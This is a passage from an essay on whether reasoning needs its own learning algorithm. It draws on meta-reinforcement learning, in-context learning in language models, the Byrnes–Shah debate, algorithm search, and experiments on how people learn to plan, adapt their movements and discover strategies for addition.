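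People also adapt on two time scales. *Two time scales of adaptation in human learning rates* found that people adjusted how strongly they responded to new information, but couldn't determine whether the adjustments were in neural activity or in neural connections.

None of these tasks requires much reasoning. A later extension of Wang and colleagues' model, described in *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023), comes closest. The network uses a learned model of its surroundings to simulate the results of possible actions. The simulated experience changes the network's activity, which changes what it does next. An older method called Dyna also learns from simulated experience, but by updating parameters. If people think in a similar way, working through a problem in one's head could be a fast form of learning that slower learning has set up.

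### A gate to working memory

In their 2006 paper *Making Working Memory Work*, Randall O'Reilly and Michael Frank offered a different account of how the prefrontal cortex learns to control thinking. They wanted to avoid explaining control by a "homunculus", a little person in the head who makes all the decisions. In their model, the prefrontal cortex stores information and the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, act as a gate. When the gate opens, new information replaces what was in a part of working memory, and while it is closed, the old information stays.

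In the test task, the model saw one character at a time. If the last digit was 1, it had to respond to an X that came right after an A. If the last digit was 2, it had to respond to a Y that came right after a B. The model therefore had to keep the digit in memory, sometimes for a long time, while replacing the letters. It learned when to open each gate from dopamine-like signals, which made a choice more likely if that choice tended to lead to reward.

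Opening a gate is thus an action the brain can learn like any other. This is close to Byrnes's account, in which ordinary reinforcement learning teaches a system which mental step to take. The model has several learning mechanisms, including one that trains a gate specific to working memory. But reward signals train this gate in much the same way as they would train a movement.

The gating model and the meta-reinforcement learning model have a lot in common. Duan and colleagues built their network from units with adjustable gates, which determine how much old information to keep. During slow training on bandit tasks, the network also learned what to store and when to replace it. Gates aren't essential for this, since Hattori and colleagues got similar behaviour from simulated networks without them. The models differ mainly in how they use stored information. In O'Reilly and Frank's task,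 the model uses a stored digit to select which rule to follow. In a bandit task, the network uses stored results to track which lever has been paying out, so storing them amounts to learning.

### One learning algorithm or two?

Duan and colleagues' system has only one learning algorithm if the term means a rule that changes stored parameters. That algorithm is ordinary reinforcement learning, and during a game the trained network just uses what it has already learned. Under a broader definition, which counts anything that improves performance through experience, what the network does during a game is a second learning algorithm. Hattori and colleagues use the broader definition when they say that the mouse brain has two algorithms.

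The choice of definition matters less for reasoning than it might seem. In these systems, the outer loop is ordinary learning, and it produces the fast learner. Someone who thinks reasoning needs a separate outer loop would have to show that ordinary learning needs another learning process above it, and neither Duan and colleagues' experiment nor Wang and colleagues' model shows this. If reasoning resembles this fast learning, these results support Byrnes's claim that ordinary learning can produce reasoning.

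They do show that a slow process can be essential. The fast learner would not exist without it, and can make mistakes that it can't correct on its own. A network trained on bandits with stable payouts would rely too much on old results if the payouts started to change, and only more slow training could fix this. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* makes this point about two-level systems in general. The fast level can be efficient but wrong, while the slow level needs far more experience but is corrected by actual outcomes.

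### Learning from the prompt

After the slow process of pretraining, language models can also learn quickly from a prompt, without changing their parameters. This is called in-context learning. If a prompt contains "3 → 7, 5 → 11, 10 →", a good model is likely to continue with 21, because doubling and adding one fits both examples. OpenAI drew attention to in-context learning in 2020 with GPT-3, a language model that could often do a new task when given a few examples in its prompt.

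Byrnes doubts that this kind of learning can go far enough. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, he considers a system that finishes training with a good understanding of the world and then keeps extending that understanding without the training algorithm. He says this would require "solving the problem twice", because gradient descent would have to build up knowledge without limit by changing parameters, and the trained network would have to do the same by changing its activity, using a method no one had designed. Byrnes considers this ability the core problem of AGI, so he thinks it more likely that developers will solve it once and leave the training algorithm running while the system is in use.

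Byrnes also sees a problem with the training. Suppose developers train a network to learn biology from a textbook and then answer questions about it. The network can do well by learning from the book or by already knowing biology. Any training that makes the network more knowledgeable reduces its need to learn from what it reads. He says evolution avoided this problem because the human genome is too small to hold much knowledge of the world, so people have to learn.

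But some training data does reward learning on the spot. Duan and colleagues drew a new bandit problem for every game, so their network could never know the answer in advance. Ordinary text also rewards this kind of learning. A novel introduces characters who appear nowhere else, and a model can predict the last chapter better if it has learned about them from the earlier ones. This weakens Byrnes's argument about training, though it doesn't show how much a network can learn this way.

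Byrnes had written that human thinking depends on learning during the first half of a problem and using the result in the second half, and that GPT-3 doesn't work this way. In the comments, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied that GPT-3 does exactly this when it reads a few examples and then answers. Another commenter pointed out that GPT-3 could read a 1,000-word article and then answer questions about it, so by Byrnes's own description it was a learning algorithm.

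Byrnes answered that people also do impressive things without lasting changes to their brains. Someone who has never seen or imagined a banana hat would understand one immediately by combining what they know about bananas and hats. But he thought nobody could learn linear algebra this way, since it involves too many new concepts that build on one another. He compared GPT-3's activity to this limited, temporary understanding, and its parameters to the connections in a brain.

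Shah suggested that an AI could write new knowledge to an external memory instead of changing its parameters, or store it in the activity of a very large recurrent network. He also doubted that most people could keep building new ideas on top of earlier ones, especially without paper. Byrnes replied that capacity wasn't the main problem. He thought a list of notes would become harder to use as it grew, whereas someone who repairs bicycles for a living knows thousands of connected facts about how a chain looks, feels and moves, and the right ones come to mind when they matter.

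A third commenter agreed with Byrnes that two stores of knowledge would be strange. A system might learn English in training and French in use, and use completely different mechanisms for each. If it later read that something it had learned in training was false, the false version would still be in its parameters. Shah, however, found this plausible. He expected developers to move new knowledge into the parameters from time to time, and compared this to a theory that sleep consolidates the day's experiences in the brain's connections.

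Shah and Byrnes disagreed mainly about whether a reasonably efficient AGI could work without changing its own parameters after training. Shah thought it could, but Byrnes thought such a system would be limited in what it could do, however much computation it had.

### How far learning without parameter changes has gone

GPT-3 could take in only about 2,000 tokens at a time, so a long article was enough to reach its limit. In 2024, Google reported that Gemini 1.5 could take in more than a million. The company gave the model a grammar book, a dictionary and several hundred example sentences for Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers. The model then translated English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same materials.

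That is much more than Byrnes's banana hat, and it is hard not to call it learning. But *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?*, a follow-up by Seth Aycock and colleagues, found that almost all the benefit came from the example sentences rather than the explanations of grammar. The models seemed to learn more by matching examples than by mastering a system of concepts. This gives some support to both sides of the 2021 exchange, although the models tested are now old.

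The star-graph experiments offer a more controlled comparison. When they had to choose a path without writing out any steps, transformers that read the graph in the prompt failed, but Noroozizadeh and colleagues' network, which had memorised its graph, succeeded. That network had arranged the stored points in roughly the kind of useful structure Byrnes was talking about. The two experiments also differ in other ways, and a model that can write out its steps has less need for this structure.

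Some researchers are trying to combine the two kinds of learning. One commenter on Byrnes's post predicted that the inner process would eventually change the parameters too, perhaps with a learned update rule. The model in *Self-Adapting Language Models* partly does this by directing its own further training. It has learned what to train on, but it still updates its parameters with gradient descent rather than a learned rule.

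The argument about solving the problem twice is strongest as a prediction that developers will keep changing parameters during use if that turns out to be the easier way to get lasting knowledge. It has held up less well as an argument that a second learner is unlikely to arise. The developers of GPT-3 wrote one learning algorithm, and training produced a useful form of a second one that nobody had designed.

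### Is training on chains of thought a second level?

Reinforcement learning on long chains of thought also seems to have two levels. Within one problem, the model tries an approach, detects a mistake and uses what it learned to try another. Across many problems, training changes the parameters so that this search works better.

This has revived an argument about evolution. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that evolution is a bad analogy for AI training because what animals learn during their lives is lost when their generation dies, and evolution only slightly changes the mix of traits in the next one. A commenter later asked whether the trend towards "bi-level optimization via chain-of-thought" made the analogy look better. In this comparison, a chain of thought corresponds to an animal's life and training corresponds to evolution.

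The person who replied to this comment gave two differences between evolution and training. Evolution can't write what an animal saw or thought into its offspring's genes, whereas training can change a model in response to the contents of a chain of thought. A model also keeps what it learned before, because it doesn't start again from random parameters after each chain. The same person found it unclear whether a single chain of thought or the whole training process should count as a lifetime.

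The first difference matters most for whether reasoning needs a separate outer loop. GRPO acts directly on the reasoning steps, whereas natural selection acts on whole animals, through how many offspring they have. Training on chains of thought is therefore more like teaching a sequence of actions than like designing a brain. It does have two levels, but in the same sense as the bandit experiment, with the text in the role of the network's activity. The outer level is a second training stage that uses ordinary learning.

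### Who invents the learning algorithm?

Byrnes claimed in 2021 that a design loop had never really produced a learning algorithm in AI. He thought meta-learning research only adjusted settings in algorithms people had written, and that any exceptions had not produced state-of-the-art results.

He also expected a search for an AGI's learning algorithm to be too slow, because learning algorithms take so long to run. If each test takes a month, a search that tests one candidate at a time gets only 12 results a year. Developers would do better to study each result and work out what to change.

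A commenter objected that a search had already invented a well-known algorithm. In *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Co-Reyes, Miao and colleagues (2021) used a program to search for loss functions for reinforcement learning agents. The program built candidates from simple operations, tested how well agents learned with them and developed the better ones further. Co-Reyes and colleagues report that the search rediscovered temporal-difference learning when it started from scratch on simple tasks.

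That method lets an agent learn before it knows the final outcome. Suppose it expects a total reward of 5 from its present position. It makes a move, gets a reward of 1 and expects another 6 from its new position. The better estimate for the old position is therefore 7, and the agent moves its estimate from 5 towards 7. In symbols,

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

where V(s) is the old position's estimate, V(s′) is the new position's, r is the reward, α is the size of the step and γ reduces the weight of later rewards. In the example γ is 1.

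When the search started from an existing algorithm instead, it found two new variants that also worked well on tasks not used in the search, including some Atari video games.

Byrnes was not persuaded that this counted as invention. The researchers knew that temporal-difference learning was good and made sure their search could express it. Byrnes guessed that anyone running the best algorithm from the search would have to write many thousands of lines of ordinary code around the short formula that the search had found. The researchers could also explain why the formula made sense. Byrnes thought it unlikely that a search would produce an AGI whose way of learning nobody understood. He said that searches like this one could still be important, and that a few more of them might be enough to reach AGI.

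The scale of the search is consistent with his argument about time. According to Langdon's bibliography of genetic programming, the search evaluated around 20,000 programs in roughly 72 hours on 300 processors. That is about one processor-hour per program, which was possible only because the test tasks were so simple.

Junhyuk Oh and colleagues gave a stronger counter-example in *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (*Nature*, 2025). They searched for a learning rule using the experience of many agents in many complex environments. The rule they found did better than all existing ones on a standard set of Atari games, and it beat several leading algorithms on difficult tests that were not used in the search. This removes one of Byrnes's reasons, because a learning rule found by search has now given state-of-the-art results.

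It is also harder to understand than a short formula, because a neural network computes the updates. But people designed that network, the agents and the search procedure, and they invented the gradient descent that the search used. So the search falls somewhere between tuning a few settings and the evolution of the brain.

Midler and Vazquez (2026) simulate evolution in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* to study how selection could give neural networks structure that helps them learn. The journal assessed the study as useful but its evidence as incomplete.

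Oh and colleagues' rule is a general one for learning from reward, and no part of it is specific to reasoning. If a similar search one day found the algorithm behind an AGI, Byrnes would have been wrong about who invents learning algorithms, but he could still be right that a single ordinary learning algorithm is enough to learn to reason.

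## How people learn to plan and to think

People also seem to change the way they learn. A student who takes a course on study strategies may learn everything else differently afterwards, which looks like learning that alters the learning algorithm. Byrnes discusses this objection in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*. He agrees that people can learn strategies that affect their later learning, but replies that a learning algorithm always interacts with what the learner has learned so far, and that even gradient descent takes steps that depend on the network's current state.

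Earlier learning can change the effect of the next update without changing the learning rule. Suppose a network has a single parameter, θ, with a loss of (θ − 3)² and a step size of 0.1. One update raises θ by 0.6 if it starts at 0, but by only 0.2 if earlier updates have already brought it to 2. Byrnes's reply makes a similar point about a student who has learned to recall a chapter from memory instead of rereading it. The student's brain presumably changes its connections by the same rules as before, but the new habit changes the experiences it learns from.

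Good study habits don't seem to come naturally. *The science of effective learning with spacing and retrieval practice* (Carpenter, Pan and Butler, 2022) reports that learners underuse effective strategies. *Acquiring an Accurate Mental Model of Human Learning* (Pan and Bjork, 2020) argues that learning well requires understanding some unintuitive properties of human memory. If the brain had a mechanism that was good at improving its own study methods, we might expect it to find these strategies after years of school. Their underuse is only weak evidence against such a mechanism, though, because the benefit of spacing out practice often appears weeks later, when any learner would struggle to tell what caused it.

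Byrnes's reply also assumes that ordinary learning can teach people which mental steps to take. Psychologists can test this if they find a way to observe the steps.

### Making thoughts visible

*A computational process-tracing method for measuring people's planning strategies* (Jain, Callaway and colleagues, 2022) describes a computer task designed for this. The participant guides a spider from the centre of a web to its edge in three moves, along one of six routes. Every location hides a gain or a loss. Before moving, the participant can click on any number of locations to reveal their values, usually for a fee of $1 each. The score is the total value of the three locations on the chosen route, minus the fees.

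Each click stands for a thought, such as imagining how good it would be to end up in a certain place. The clicks show what the participant considered, in what order, and when they stopped planning. People use many strategies, and Jain and colleagues distinguish 79. One participant began by checking two of the nearest locations and choosing a route, but by the last web was checking three possible destinations instead.

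The method may miss planning that participants do without clicking, and Jain and colleagues acknowledge that having to click might change how people think.

### Thinking as a series of costly choices

A participant has to decide where to send the spider, but also what to think about first. Researchers describe this as a decision problem of its own, with four parts:

M = (B, C ∪ {⊥}, T, r)

B is the set of belief states, each recording what the participant knows so far. C is the set of mental operations, here the clicks, and ⊥ is the decision to stop planning. T describes how each operation changes the belief state. The reward r is negative for each click because clicks cost money. The reward for stopping is the expected value of the best route known at that point.

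In one common version of the task, the values are −4, −2, 2 or 4 for the nearest locations and −48, −24, 24 or 48 for the final ones. Before any clicks, every route is worth $0 on average. A click on a final location reveals a gain half the time, and that gain averages $36. If it reveals a loss, the participant can choose a route to another destination, which is still worth $0 on average. The click therefore raises expected earnings by $18 and costs $1, while a click on one of the nearest locations also costs $1 but raises them by only $1.50.

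In *Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people’s planning strategies*, Callaway, Jain and colleagues (2022) calculated the best complete strategy for this version. The strategy is to check the final locations first and stop as soon as 48 appears, without checking what lies along the way.

People are unlikely to do such calculations each time, and they quickly become infeasible in larger problems. The theory of *metacognitive reinforcement learning* holds that people learn by trial and error which mental operations are worth performing. In its most successful version, a strategy is a set of weights, w, on features of the available operations, f. Examples of features are how uncertain a location's value is, whether it lies on the most promising route, and how often the participant has clicked there before. The probability of an operation c in belief state b is then

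P(c|b) ∝ exp(w₁f₁(b,c) + w₂f₂(b,c) + …)

After each web, a policy gradient adjusts the weights according to how well the planning worked. This is close to Byrnes's claim about chains of reasoning. Because every web shares the same features, if clicking a distant location works well in one web, clicks on distant locations become more likely in the next. But the researchers chose the more than 50 features themselves, so the theory doesn't explain how people come to notice the right ones.

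### Learning how much to plan

In *Have I done enough planning or should I plan more?*, He, Jain and Lieder (2022) gave each participant 35 webs. In some groups the gains and losses ran into the hundreds, which made planning worthwhile, while in others they never exceeded 6. Over time, participants clicked more when the amounts were large and less when they were small, so they evidently learned to control how much they planned. They averaged 0.6 clicks per web when the amounts were small and clicks were expensive, and about 5.6 when the amounts were large.

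In *What are the mechanisms underlying metacognitive learning?*, He and Lieder (2023) combined these results with an experiment in which different groups had to learn different ways of planning. They fitted 86 models to the clicks of 382 participants. The table shows the estimated share of people whom each type of model described best:

| Type of model | All 382 participants | The 224 who showed learning |
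|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient | 41% | 47% |
| Learning the value of each mental operation | 20% | 21% |
| Forming mental habits, regardless of reward | 6% | 7% |
| No learning | 34% | 25% |

Learning the value of each operation is also a form of reinforcement learning, so some version of ordinary reward learning best described about two thirds of the learners. This is reasonably good support for Byrnes's side. But a model that never learns best described a quarter of the people who had clearly changed their planning, so the learning models must be missing something. The best model in a comparison can also still describe people poorly, since it only has to beat the others. The policy-gradient models didn't learn some strategies as much as the participants did, such as looking only at the nearest locations when these mattered most.

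He and Lieder also tested whether people have a separate mechanism for deciding when to stop planning. In some models, the learner first decides whether to continue and then chooses a planning operation, while in others, stopping is just one more operation to learn about. The models without a separate stopping decision fit about 85% of the learners better.

An earlier experiment, with only 39 participants, suggested the opposite. In *How do people learn how to plan?*, Jain, Gupta and colleagues (2019) found that policy-gradient models fitted poorly and that adding a separate stopping stage improved a model that learned the value of operations. Without that stage, the model improved on its initial strategy in 69% of cases, compared with 97% for people. With it, the model's figure rose to about 85%. The later experiments are larger, but the two projects also fitted their models differently,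 so I wouldn't treat the matter as settled. Even if people do have a separate stopping stage, it would be a form of run-time control, and ordinary learning might still have trained it.

### Discovering a strategy nobody taught

Learning when to use a familiar strategy may be easier than inventing a new one. In *Experience-driven discovery of planning strategies*, He and Lieder (2024) designed a web of locations whose best strategy was so unusual that participants were unlikely to know it already. Only one branch began with a gain, and it had two possible destinations, one worth 50 and the other −50. Participants lost 1 point for each click on the nearest locations, 3 for the middle ones and 30 for the final ones.

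The best strategy is to find the right branch using clicks that deduct few points, and then give up 30 points to reveal exactly one of its two destinations. If that destination is worth 50, the participant should go there, and if it is worth −50, the other must be worth 50. The 30-point click guarantees the participant 50 points, whereas choosing between the two destinations without it would earn 0 on average. A second 30-point click would reveal nothing new.

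Only 0.8% of the 349 participants used this strategy in the first web, but 28.6% used it in the 120th. Participants had received almost no instruction, so many must have found it through experience. Still, most hadn't found it after 120 attempts.

He and Lieder showed in simulations that a policy gradient can discover the strategy from scratch if its settings, such as the learning rate, are well chosen. The policy gradient also best described about 61% of participants, compared with 39% for mental habits. Fewer than 1% were best described by a model that learned to choose from a list of 79 ready-made strategies, although that list contained only an approximation of the best strategy.

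However, when He and Lieder fitted the models' settings to each participant's clicks, the simulated learners found the strategy more slowly than the real people. None of the models could reproduce how some participants improved. These participants revealed every location early on, lost many points, and then switched to the best strategy. They made up 21 of the 121 people in the "mental habit" group and 15 of the other 228. The 21 probably weren't acting out of habit. The habit model may have fitted them best because they hardly changed after the sudden improvement.

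In *Individual differences in the cognitive mechanisms of planning strategy discovery*, He and Lieder (2025) tried to close the gap by adding three mechanisms to the policy gradient:

- an internal reward for thoughts that produce useful information
- a personal cost or enjoyment of mental effort
- a calculation of how much the current plan is worth, to help decide when to stop

Models with at least one of these additions fitted about 70% of participants better than the plain model did, but no version discovered the strategy as quickly as people did. The people who seemed to calculate the value of stopping did worse than those who seemed to learn it, because they tended to stop too early. They made an average of 0.4 clicks per web, while the others made 1.7.

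*Metacognitive reinforcement learning* (2025), a dissertation on this research, reports that the findings also held in a more naturalistic planning task.

### What the gap could mean

A person who reveals the whole web, sees the pattern and works out a new procedure doesn't seem to be slowly adjusting dozens of weights, and the policy gradient doesn't explain how they do it. Someone who believes reasoning has its own learning process could look for it in how people invent such procedures.

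A defender of ordinary learning can answer that these people were simply reasoning about the puzzle. They were adults with decades of practice at finding patterns, while the simulated learners had only the information in their features and initial weights. Byrnes, who thinks the brain also plans with a learned model of the world, wouldn't expect a policy gradient alone to match human performance. This answer is reasonable, but it doesn't explain how the participants got their skill at finding patterns, and an experiment lasting about 25 minutes can't show that.

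One could test this by giving some people practice with other puzzles that have hidden patterns. If they then made more sudden discoveries in the spider task, that would suggest insight depends on earlier learning. If practice made no difference, a special mechanism would seem more plausible, though the practice might also have been too short or of the wrong kind.

The gap may also come from the choice of features. He and Lieder acknowledge that their features may not cover all the intermediate strategies people try on the way to the best one. A policy gradient with better features might learn faster.

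### Learning how fast to learn

The best evidence I know of for one level of human learning above another concerns movement, not reasoning. When someone uses a computer mouse whose cursor drifts to one side, they gradually learn to compensate, often without noticing. A common model of this is

x ← αx + βe

where x is the correction the person has learned, e is the remaining error, β is the speed of learning and α is how much of the correction they retain. If the cursor is off by 5°, α is 1 and β is 0.3, the correction is 1.5° after one movement and 2.55° after two. If β is 0.4, it is 2° and then 3.2°.

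In *Reinforcement learning establishes a minimal metacognitive process*, Sugiyama, Schweighofer and Izawa (2023) tested whether reward can change α and β. Participants reached for a target with a hand they couldn't see. In some trials, a cursor showed the hand 5° away from its true position, and the target shifted so that every reach looked like a success. In the trials that followed, participants saw no cursor, only a score that affected their pay. One group got a better score the more they had adapted to the false cursor, while the other got a better score the less they had adapted.

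This arrangement separates two signals that usually go together. The error in the cursor's position drives the learning of movements, and the score can reward or punish that learning. In a first experiment, 40 participants tried to avoid losing money, and the group rewarded for adapting came to learn faster and retain more than the other group. The difference also appeared in test trials with a 7° error and no scores. No participant reported deliberately changing their aim. In a second experiment, 40 other participants earned money instead of losing it. The groups again differed in retention, but not clearly in learning speed.

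Sugiyama and colleagues conclude that a higher level of reinforcement learning adjusts motor learning. This is a fairly literal outer loop, and Byrnes's reply about study strategies doesn't cover it very well. The participants' learning process itself had become faster or slower, without their having learned a technique they could describe or choose to use.

The result gives less support to the idea that reasoning has its own learning process. The model of the higher level is an ordinary policy gradient that adjusts only two settings, and Byrnes wouldn't count that as designing a new algorithm. If reasoning works similarly, reward might teach people, for example, how quickly to revise a belief, but this experiment can't show whether it does.

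### How children find better ways to add

Young children often work out 2 + 6 by putting up two fingers, then six, and counting them all. Later, many start from the larger number and count "seven, eight". Psychologists have studied this change closely because children can discover the shorter method without anyone teaching it.

In 1984, Robert Siegler and Jeff Shrager published a computer model that learned associations between problems and answers. It answered from memory if the association was strong enough, and otherwise it counted. It could get better at choosing between memory and counting, but it couldn't invent a new way to count.

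*SCADS* (Shrager and Siegler, 1998) added a metacognitive part to a model of how children learn addition, so that the model could discover new methods. Once the program has practised a method enough to free up some attention, it tries to shorten the method, for example by leaving out repeated steps. It then checks whether the shorter version still meets the requirements of addition, such as including both numbers. The program discovers the same methods as children, in the same order, and like children it does so without trial and error and without having failed first.

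This is a problem for an account based only on reward. A learner that used only a policy gradient should often try methods that make no sense, such as counting one number twice and ignoring the other, but something seems to rule these out in advance. The metacognitive part of SCADS is closer to a separate reasoning learner than anything in the planning models, because it creates new procedures for thinking.

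But Shrager and Siegler wrote that part themselves. Their program shows that such a supervisor could produce the pattern seen in children, but it doesn't show that children have one or how they would have got it. A child might also learn what addition has to achieve in the ordinary way, for example by putting two piles of sweets together, and use that knowledge to reject bad methods.

Psychologists have also disagreed about how much metacognitive supervision is needed to explain the data. In *Strategy Discovery as a Competitive Negotiation between Metacognitive and Associative Mechanisms*, Crowley, Shrager and Siegler (1997) argue that neither metacognitive nor associative mechanisms alone can explain how children's strategies vary and change, and propose that the two compete. Jones and VanLehn, however, modelled the shift to the shorter method, including the intermediate strategies, with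 what they call "a single, simple learning mechanism". If quite different programs can imitate the same children, we can't infer which mechanism the children use from how well a program imitates them.

### Teaching people to plan

Most people don't have to discover every method for themselves. Callaway and colleagues built a computer tutor that gives people feedback on how they plan in the spider task. It compares each click with the best one available. After a poor click, the participant has to wait as a penalty, and the tutor shows where they should have clicked.

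They compared this training with practice alone and with feedback only on the chosen route. Participants then took a test without feedback, with scores on a scale where 0 means choosing routes at random and 100 means planning optimally or nearly so. Different people took part in each test:

| Test | Practice alone | Feedback on the route | Feedback on each planning step |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same task | 77 | 74 | 94 |
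| A harder task with five steps | 58 | 57 | 75 |
| The harder task, a day later | 58 | 49 | 81 |
| Planning a road trip | 44 | 49 | 52 |

Feedback on the planning steps helped a lot in similar tasks, because it taught nearly everyone to plan backwards from the possible destinations. It helped much less with the road trip, which looked different even though the same strategy would have worked, and it was not clearly better there than feedback on the route.

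Another experiment separated the tutor's penalties from its instructions. Participants scored 76 after practice alone, 78 with penalties only, 72 with instructions only and 88 with both. Neither penalties nor instructions made a significant difference alone. This doesn't fit a simple version of either view, since penalties alone should help if people learn to plan purely from reward, and instructions alone should help if people only need to be told the strategy. Perhaps an instruction gives people something worth trying, and the penalty gets them to keep doing it. That would resemble how worked solutions give language models attempts that reinforcement learning can then strengthen.

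In a further test, people kept using the tutor's strategy in a new environment where it had no particular advantage, so they had learned the strategy but not when to use it. By contrast, a large part of the improvement in language models trained by reinforcement learning seems to have come from learning when to use a method.

### Reasoning from other people

In *Teaching Reasoning* (1987), Richard Nisbett and colleagues defended teaching more general methods, arguing that people can learn abstract rules of inference and apply them to everyday problems. For instance, someone who has learned that small samples are unreliable may be slower to judge a restaurant by a single meal. Courses in formal logic helped much less with problems like the four-card task, so some correct rules are harder to apply than others.

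*Transfer Learning in Humans*, a review of research on how far learning carries over to new problems, gives a cautiously positive assessment of some teaching programmes that last a semester or two, reporting small to medium effects, mostly in high-school and university students. Techniques such as taking practice tests speed up the ordinary learning of a subject, but their benefits carry over little or not at all to very different tasks, so they don't make people better at thinking in general.

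People may also learn metacognition from others. Cecilia Heyes and colleagues hypothesised in *Knowing Ourselves Together* (2020) that culture teaches people how to recognise, interpret and communicate signs of their own certainty or confusion. A parent who asks "Are you sure?" may be teaching a child to do this. If the hypothesis is right, some of people's seemingly inborn ability to monitor their own thinking is learned.

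Practice could then make these lessons automatic. Conway-Smith (2026), in *Metacognitive Skill Learning*, argues that people acquire metacognitive skills mainly in the same way as motor and other cognitive skills. A learner starts with an explicit rule, such as "if you are stuck, restate the question", which takes effort to remember and apply. With practice, the rule becomes a quick routine that takes little thought. Conway-Smith supports this with computer models and sets out predictions for future experiments. On this theory, metacognition needs no special learning mechanism, even though it controls other thinking.

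It also matters whether a person has acquired a strategy or has a mechanism that produces strategies. Planning backwards is a strategy, which Callaway and colleagues could put into words, teach in one session and watch people apply where it wasn't especially useful. The process that adjusted the speed of movement learning in Sugiyama and colleagues' experiment is a mechanism, since it changed how people learned without their knowing there was anything to change. The success of a course on study strategies isn't evidence for or against a second learning algorithm, because students could learn the strategies whether they had one learning algorithm or two.

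Culture could count as an outer loop in a looser sense. Over generations, people discover ways of thinking, drop some and pass on others, so each child starts with a better collection than they could have invented alone. This process supplies what people learn but doesn't change the brain's rules for adjusting its connections. It also depends on individuals discovering methods that no one can yet teach them. In these experiments, the people who came closest to doing this were the few dozen who revealed the whole web and then changed their approach. None of the learning models reproduces what they did.
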